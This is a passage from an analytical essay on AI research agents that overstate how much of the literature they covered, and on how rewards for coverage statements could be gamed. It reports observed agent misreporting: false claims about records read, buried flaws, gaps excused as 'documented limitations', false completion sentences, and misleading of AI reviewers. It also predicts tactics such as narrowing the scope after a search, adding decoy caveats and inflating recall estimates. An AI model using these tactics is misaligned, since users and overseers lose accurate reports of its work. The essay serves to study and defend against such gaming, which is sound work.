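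OpenAI itself presents confessions as a way to detect bad behaviour, not prevent it. They could still benefit users indirectly if developers used them to find out which tasks lead agents to skip records, and then changed the training. Training a model to confess might also make its main report better or worse, because the model uses the same weights for both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that the developer switches off while the model writes its main answer.

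Showing users the confession would help more, but the doctor would then have a report in which the agent claims 150 records and a note underneath in which it admits to 120. Showing confessions would also weaken the separation that makes the method work. If users give lower ratings to answers with embarrassing confessions, and the developer trains on those ratings, the agent again has a reason to hide its gaps. The developer would have to show confessions to users but keep those confessions out of any feedback that affects the main answer's score.

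### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting in its main answer that it couldn't complete them. Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) suggest a broad but uneven improvement over o3. In the coding tests, deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. On AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, the share correctly declined rose only from 44% to 53%.

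Smaller models changed more on factual questions. Without web access, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer model declined to answer far more often, yet gave almost as many correct answers. OpenAI does not attribute this to the training on impossible tasks, and the models differ in other ways.

The problem persisted after this training. Smyth and colleagues reported that the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. That doesn't show that the training had no effect, because nobody ran o3 on the same folders. The figure also covers only incomplete reviews, and an earlier model might have left more reviews incomplete. It is also unclear how much of this training GPT-5.6 received. OpenAI was still running the same deception tests when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and had added two behaviours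 it had seen in GPT-5.1 Thinking, including using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources, but this doesn't establish that the company continued the training.

Admissions are also harder to reward when the agent could have finished the task. An agent with a broken browser can only admit the problem or make something up, but an agent with 30 unopened records could also open them. If admitting the gap scored as well as finishing, the agent would have no reason to finish. The developer would need to score a finished review highest, an admission lower and a false claim lowest, which again means checking the transcript.

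## Can coverage statements themselves be gamed?

Once a developer rewards coverage statements, an agent can look for whichever statement earns the reward with the least effort. The doctor's agent could raise its score by redefining the question, admitting to trivial gaps or running searches that were bound to find nothing, without telling the doctor anything more useful. Researchers have observed some of these manipulations, though usually in agents that nobody had rewarded for describing their coverage. Others are only predictions from the incentives, because nobody seems to have trained a research agent on such rewards.

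### Redefining the question

The doctor asked for every eligible study, and the agent found 24 of the 40 that exist. Looking over its results, the agent notices that all 24 are recent randomised trials in English. It writes:

> "This review covers randomised trials published in English since 2015. I estimate that I found 96% of them."

If 25 of the 40 studies fit that description, the estimate is exactly right and gets the full score under the squared-error rule, as an accurate estimate of 60% would. If the developer also rewards recall, the agent scores 0.96 instead of 0.60. A doctor who reads quickly may think the 96% applies to the original question, and even a careful reader may assume the agent had a good reason for the limits.

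Nobody seems to have caught an agent changing its scope after a search to raise a coverage figure, so this manipulation is only predicted. Agents do often answer a different question from the one they were given. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* tested eight combinations of model and software on 100 scientific tasks and used an AI judge to search the records of all 800 runs for 45 kinds of failure. The judge found that in 68.1% of runs, the agent had chosen a measure that did not fit the aim of the research. One task called for a prediction error, but Claude Sonnet 5 reported a correct calculation of how far technology adoption differed between small firms of different sizes, which could not answer the question.

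Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly reports that when he gave agents hard tasks with fuzzy or complex constraints, they very often relaxed the constraints and only sometimes mentioned it.

Agents can switch to a different question before they have any results. In one of the 800 runs, an agent read a paper on battery ageing, acknowledged that the paper's diagnostic method worked, and then chose a different question about operating conditions. When the results contradicted its hypothesis, the agent reinterpreted them without returning to the original task. Requiring the agent to write down its target before searching would not have helped here unless someone else compared that target with the request.

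Percentages are especially easy to manipulate because they depend on the denominator. Another agent in the same study collected 8,729 papers with 15 broad queries and reported that 4% qualified for its review. That figure mostly reflected how many irrelevant papers the queries returned.

Gupta and colleagues avoid the problem in DeepSearchQA by fixing the list of correct answers in advance, so an agent that answers a narrower question loses recall. They also saw agents pad their lists with doubtful items to catch more correct ones. The doctor's agent could raise its recall from 60% to 75% by listing all 150 records, 30 of which are eligible, but its precision would fall to 20% and its F1 score from 0.75 to 0.32. A fixed list combined with a penalty for wrong items therefore deals with both tactics.

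### Caveats that would fit any report

"My search may have missed some relevant studies" is true of almost every review. If a rubric gives marks for discussing limitations, an agent can add this sentence to every report without checking its transcript. It is unclear whether graders would reward it, because nobody seems to have tested the same report with only the specificity of its limitations changed. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers.

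In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent rework the presentation of more than 500 unpublished papers and told it to leave the methods and results alone. The average score from three AI reviewers rose by 1.21 points on a ten-point scale. One paper that the team examined closely rose from 3 to 6. Its new version disclosed a few minor limitations, and the AI reviewer's two new criticisms matched them. Three of the reviewer's six original criticisms disappeared, and the other three became milder. The team concludes that the reviewer treated an acknowledged limitation as a resolved one.

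That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. One criticism that disappeared was that the paper had no analysis of computational complexity, and the new version had added some. When three people compared 30 of the papers with their reworked versions, they judged that only 20 had kept their scientific content, and the main conclusions had changed most. Some of the higher scores may therefore reflect stronger claims rather than better presentation. The AI reviewers also still took some account of substance. When a paper had a concrete weakness, such as testing on a single dataset, its score stopped rising at about 5 to 5.5.

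In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found that automated edits guided by a model's reviews worked only in some settings, where they raised the overall score of 36% of 984 papers. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) examines articles that human reviewers scored low but language models did not. In several cases the models also noted limitations, but in a more positive tone and without lowering the score. One suggested explanation is that models rely heavily on how a paper describes its own limitations. If graders of research reports do the same, an agent's wording would influence how serious the gaps in its research appear.

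Other findings suggest that caveats can lower scores. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the models it tested as judges were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, even though the wording did not affect whether the answer was correct, but those models are now old. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, 40% of the revisions that removed self-deprecating words such as "preliminary" counted as an improvement, compared with 31% of all revisions, though most revisions changed several things at once. Human authors seem to expect the same treatment. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports that they play down serious limitations partly because they fear rejection.

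Graders may dislike doubts about the main finding but think well of an author who admits to something minor. This is a guess, but it would explain these results. If it is right, the agent's best strategy would be to admit that it did not search conference abstracts from before 1990 and not mention the 30 records it never opened. So far, the evidence for this kind of decoy comes from one reworked paper, and its use in coverage statements is only predicted.

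### Real gaps where few people will look

An agent can also disclose an important gap in a place that most readers skip, and researchers have observed this repeatedly. In one run from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, an agent compared a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network. Its abstract opened with the claim that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. In a later section reviewing its own work, the agent called this finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had almost certainly failed to train. It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison in a single line of code, but it did neither.

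The judge in that study found the same general pattern in 82.5% of runs, in which the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and then delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most common of the 45 kinds of failure. The figure is rough because the tasks required every agent to review its own report, which probably exposed more flaws, and because the researchers are less confident in this group of labels than in the others.

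Greenblatt found that agents sometimes listed unfinished work under limitations, but worded it so that a reader couldn't tell they had simply skipped part of the task. He once asked an agent to merge several approaches to a problem and describe how they differed. One approach was cheating. A close reader could work this out from the description, but it didn't draw attention to the cheating, and he wasted time having the agent merge and tune the results. When he asked directly, the agent acknowledged the cheating at once.

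Measurements of candour can overstate how much users are told. In OverclaimBench, an agent can get credit for an admission that appears only in a saved report the user never opens. Some of the 19.6% of incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues classed as admissions may therefore have been less candid in practice.

### Admitting a gap instead of closing it

An agent rewarded for disclosing gaps in its work may disclose them instead of filling them. Greenblatt saw agents do this without any such reward. When an AI reviewer pointed out that part of a task was missing, the agent often replied that the gap was a documented limitation and so didn't need fixing, or that it belonged in future work. These excuses often satisfied AI reviewers. The agents were much more responsive when a human user even hinted that something needed doing.

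AI agents' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved things they had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for the exact type of cheating involved, though such instructions generally helped. This evidence comes from one researcher's use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it shows that agents can mislead AI reviewers but not how often. It matters for coverage statements because the grader in training is often a similar model reading a similar write-up.

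Greenblatt also tried something close to a required coverage statement. His software kept an agent running until it wrote a fixed sentence saying it had completed the task thoroughly and gone through a checklist. Sometimes the agent wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. If nobody compares a mandatory line about unopened records with the log, agents could likewise write it just to be allowed to stop.

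Even a truthful disclosure may leave the user with a poor answer. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* concludes that disclosure did not make up for unopened sources in one run, where an agent using GLM-5.2 had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from producing a litre of argan oil. The agent needed to know how much energy the extraction uses, but after one unsuccessful search it noted that the data were "not readily available". The most relevant paper was behind a paywall, so the agent used it only as evidence that such a study existed. It never checked the standard databases of industrial energy use and emissions. Instead, it used figures for rapeseed and coconut and disclosed the substitution in its limitations section. The run scored about 0.26 out of 1.

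The disclosure still had some value, since readers could learn from it that the estimate rested on other crops. But "not readily available" implies that the agent had run into an obstacle, when it had barely looked. It would have been more informative to say that it ran one search for the energy figures and did not consult the main databases. A grader should give the agent some credit for disclosing the substitution and none for the sources it didn't consult. If the grader combines disclosure and research into one mark, a developer can't tell whether training is making the agent do more research or just write better excuses for skipping it.

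### Inflating the numbers

Agents could also exploit rewards for empty searches and for estimates of recall. All the manipulations in this group are predictions, since the rewards they would exploit do not yet exist for research agents.

A fixed reward for each empty search would encourage the agent to run many easy ones. Basing the reward on a search's power would remove that incentive, but the agent could then run powerful searches for things nobody expected to exist. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 1% chance that anyone has tested the treatment in astronauts. An empty search with 90% power lowers this to about 0.1%, which the doctor would hardly notice. An equally powerful empty search for trials in children could lower the probability from 50% to 9%. A reward of −log(1 − s), where s is the search's power, would be the same for both. The developer would have to reward only searches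 on questions that the doctor asked or that clearly bear on the request.

The overlap method is even easier to exploit. Suppose the agent's first search finds 24 studies, and a slightly reworded version finds 22 of the same ones and nothing new. The estimated total is

24 × 22 / 22 = 24,

which gives a recall of 100% when the true figure is 60%. Whenever a second search finds only studies that the first one found, the formula reports that nothing is missing. An agent could do this deliberately, but it could also do it innocently, since rewording a query is the most natural way to search again. The transcript would show two searches and a correct calculation either way.

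An agent might also do very little work and describe it accurately, if it is rewarded only for accuracy. Suppose a quick search finds either 5% or 15% of the studies, with equal probability, and a thorough one finds either 40% or 80%. If the agent states the average and is penalized by the squared error, its expected penalty is 0.0025 after the quick search and 0.04 after the thorough one, because the thorough search's result is harder to predict. To make the thorough search worthwhile, the developer has to add a reward for recall. The average recall differs by 50 percentage points, so the reward for full recall must be more than 0.075, and higher still to make up for the extra work.

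Small models trained to state their confidence have already learned to do something like this, by giving deliberately wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. Stating a low recall accurately may be harder. The models Kim and colleagues tested tended to guess too high when they had seen almost none of an article, so an agent would first have to learn to recognise how little it had found.

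### Opening a file without reading it

An agent could satisfy OverclaimBench's one-line rule in seconds by running a single text search that returns a line from every file in a folder. It could then truthfully say that it had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues observed the shallow reading that such a rule permits. In about 65 of the runs that touched every file (17.8%), the agents read less than half of the lines. They read the backlog and the proofs, the largest folders, least thoroughly. The agents had no reason to know how the researchers would count files, so this is not evidence of gaming. But an agent trained against the one-line rule would have a reason to read like this all the time.

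A stricter rule could measure coverage as the share of lines that reached the agent. Agents would then print whole files, including parts any sensible reader would skip, which would cost money and fill the context window. The rule also wouldn't guarantee that agents paid attention to those lines. Agents that had received every line needed to recognise a planted defect still failed to report it about 17% of the time. Agents can also falsify transcripts, so the record must come from outside the agent.

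### Defences and their costs

No single defence stops all of these manipulations. The table pairs each one with the defence that bears on it most directly.

| Manipulation | Status | Defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the target after the search | Predicted; agents already swap questions and measures | The user or developer fixes the target before the search | The agent cannot easily adapt to a badly framed question |
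| Generic or trivial caveats | Vague and decoy limitations observed; their use to earn coverage marks predicted | Credit only for specific gaps that the log can confirm | No credit for honest doubts that nobody can check |
| Real gaps where few will read them | Observed | Credit only if the gap appears in a fixed place near the top | Longer openings, which readers may learn to skip |
| Admitting a gap instead of closing it | Observed | Separate rewards for coverage and candour | The developer must measure coverage and choose the weights |
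| Many easy empty searches | Predicted | Payment only for questions fixed in advance, with random re-searching by a second party | Fewer searches on the agent's own initiative, and extra search costs |
| Near-identical searches | Predicted | A second party searches again by a different route | Extra searches, and noisy results when few studies exist |
| Low coverage predicted accurately | Predicted; similar behaviour observed in training on confidence | A separate reward for coverage | Training needs tasks with known totals |
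| One line per file | Shallow reading observed; deliberate use predicted | The environment keeps the log and counts lines, not files | More text to process, and less freedom to skim |

An agent can still change the scope of its search after the target is fixed. Medical reviewers often publish a protocol before they search, and they can depart from it if they explain why. An agent could similarly report that it covered 24 of an estimated 40 studies for the question the doctor asked, and 24 of 25 recent randomised trials in English. The doctor might find the second figure useful, but the grader would score only the first, so the agent would gain nothing by leaving the first out.

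Random re-searching works better for training than for judging a single report. Suppose a second searcher finds ten eligible studies by an independent route, and six of them are on the agent's list. That suggests a recall of 60%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A doctor couldn't reliably tell from this whether the review found 50% or 70% of the eligible studies. In training, such errors average out over many runs, and the developer needs to audit only some of them, as long as the agent can't predict which ones.

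If the developer rewards only specific and checkable gaps, the agent earns nothing for reporting a suspicion that the log can't confirm, even if the doctor would want to know about it. For example, the agent might suspect that companies have left unfavourable trials unpublished. It could include this suspicion in its estimate of recall, which the developer scores separately, and explain it in the text without earning or losing marks.

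Too many checks can make the work worse. Greenblatt eventually fixed most of the premature stopping by splitting tasks into smaller pieces, adding checklists and having other agents review the results, but this made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long on the steps, while with a less thorough one it skipped parts of the task again. He found no instructions that reliably avoided both problems.

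### What gets past these defences

A target can be too narrow from the start. If the doctor asks the agent to help define the question, the agent can suggest limits that make the search easy, and the doctor may approve them without knowing that they exclude 15 of the 40 studies. Fixing the target in advance then keeps the bad definition in place. A second person could review the scope, but they would need to know the subject well enough to see what was missing.

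A second search can miss the same studies that the agent missed. If neither searcher thinks of the unusual terms that some studies use, the audit will overstate the agent's recall, just as an incomplete list of known studies would. The risk is greatest when the second searcher is another copy of the same model. Using a different model should reduce the risk but won't remove it, because some studies are hard for any searcher to find.

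Logs can show that text reached the agent, but not whether the agent paid attention to it. Graders could ask questions about randomly chosen passages, but an agent with the files still in its context could look up the answers at that point, even if it hadn't considered those passages in its review. Planted errors are a better test because the agent has to notice them unprompted, but developers can plant them only in material they control.

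Misleading emphasis may be the hardest kind of gaming to police. An agent can put "30 of 150 records not opened" in the required place, then add a sentence suggesting that those records were unlikely to matter, which it might even believe. The stated gap is specific and matches the log, so the agent gets credit for disclosing it, but the doctor still decides not to look at the 30 records, six of which are eligible. A developer could penalise unsupported reassurance, but the grader would have to judge how a reader will interpret a true statement, and the AI reviewers in these studies were often poor at that.
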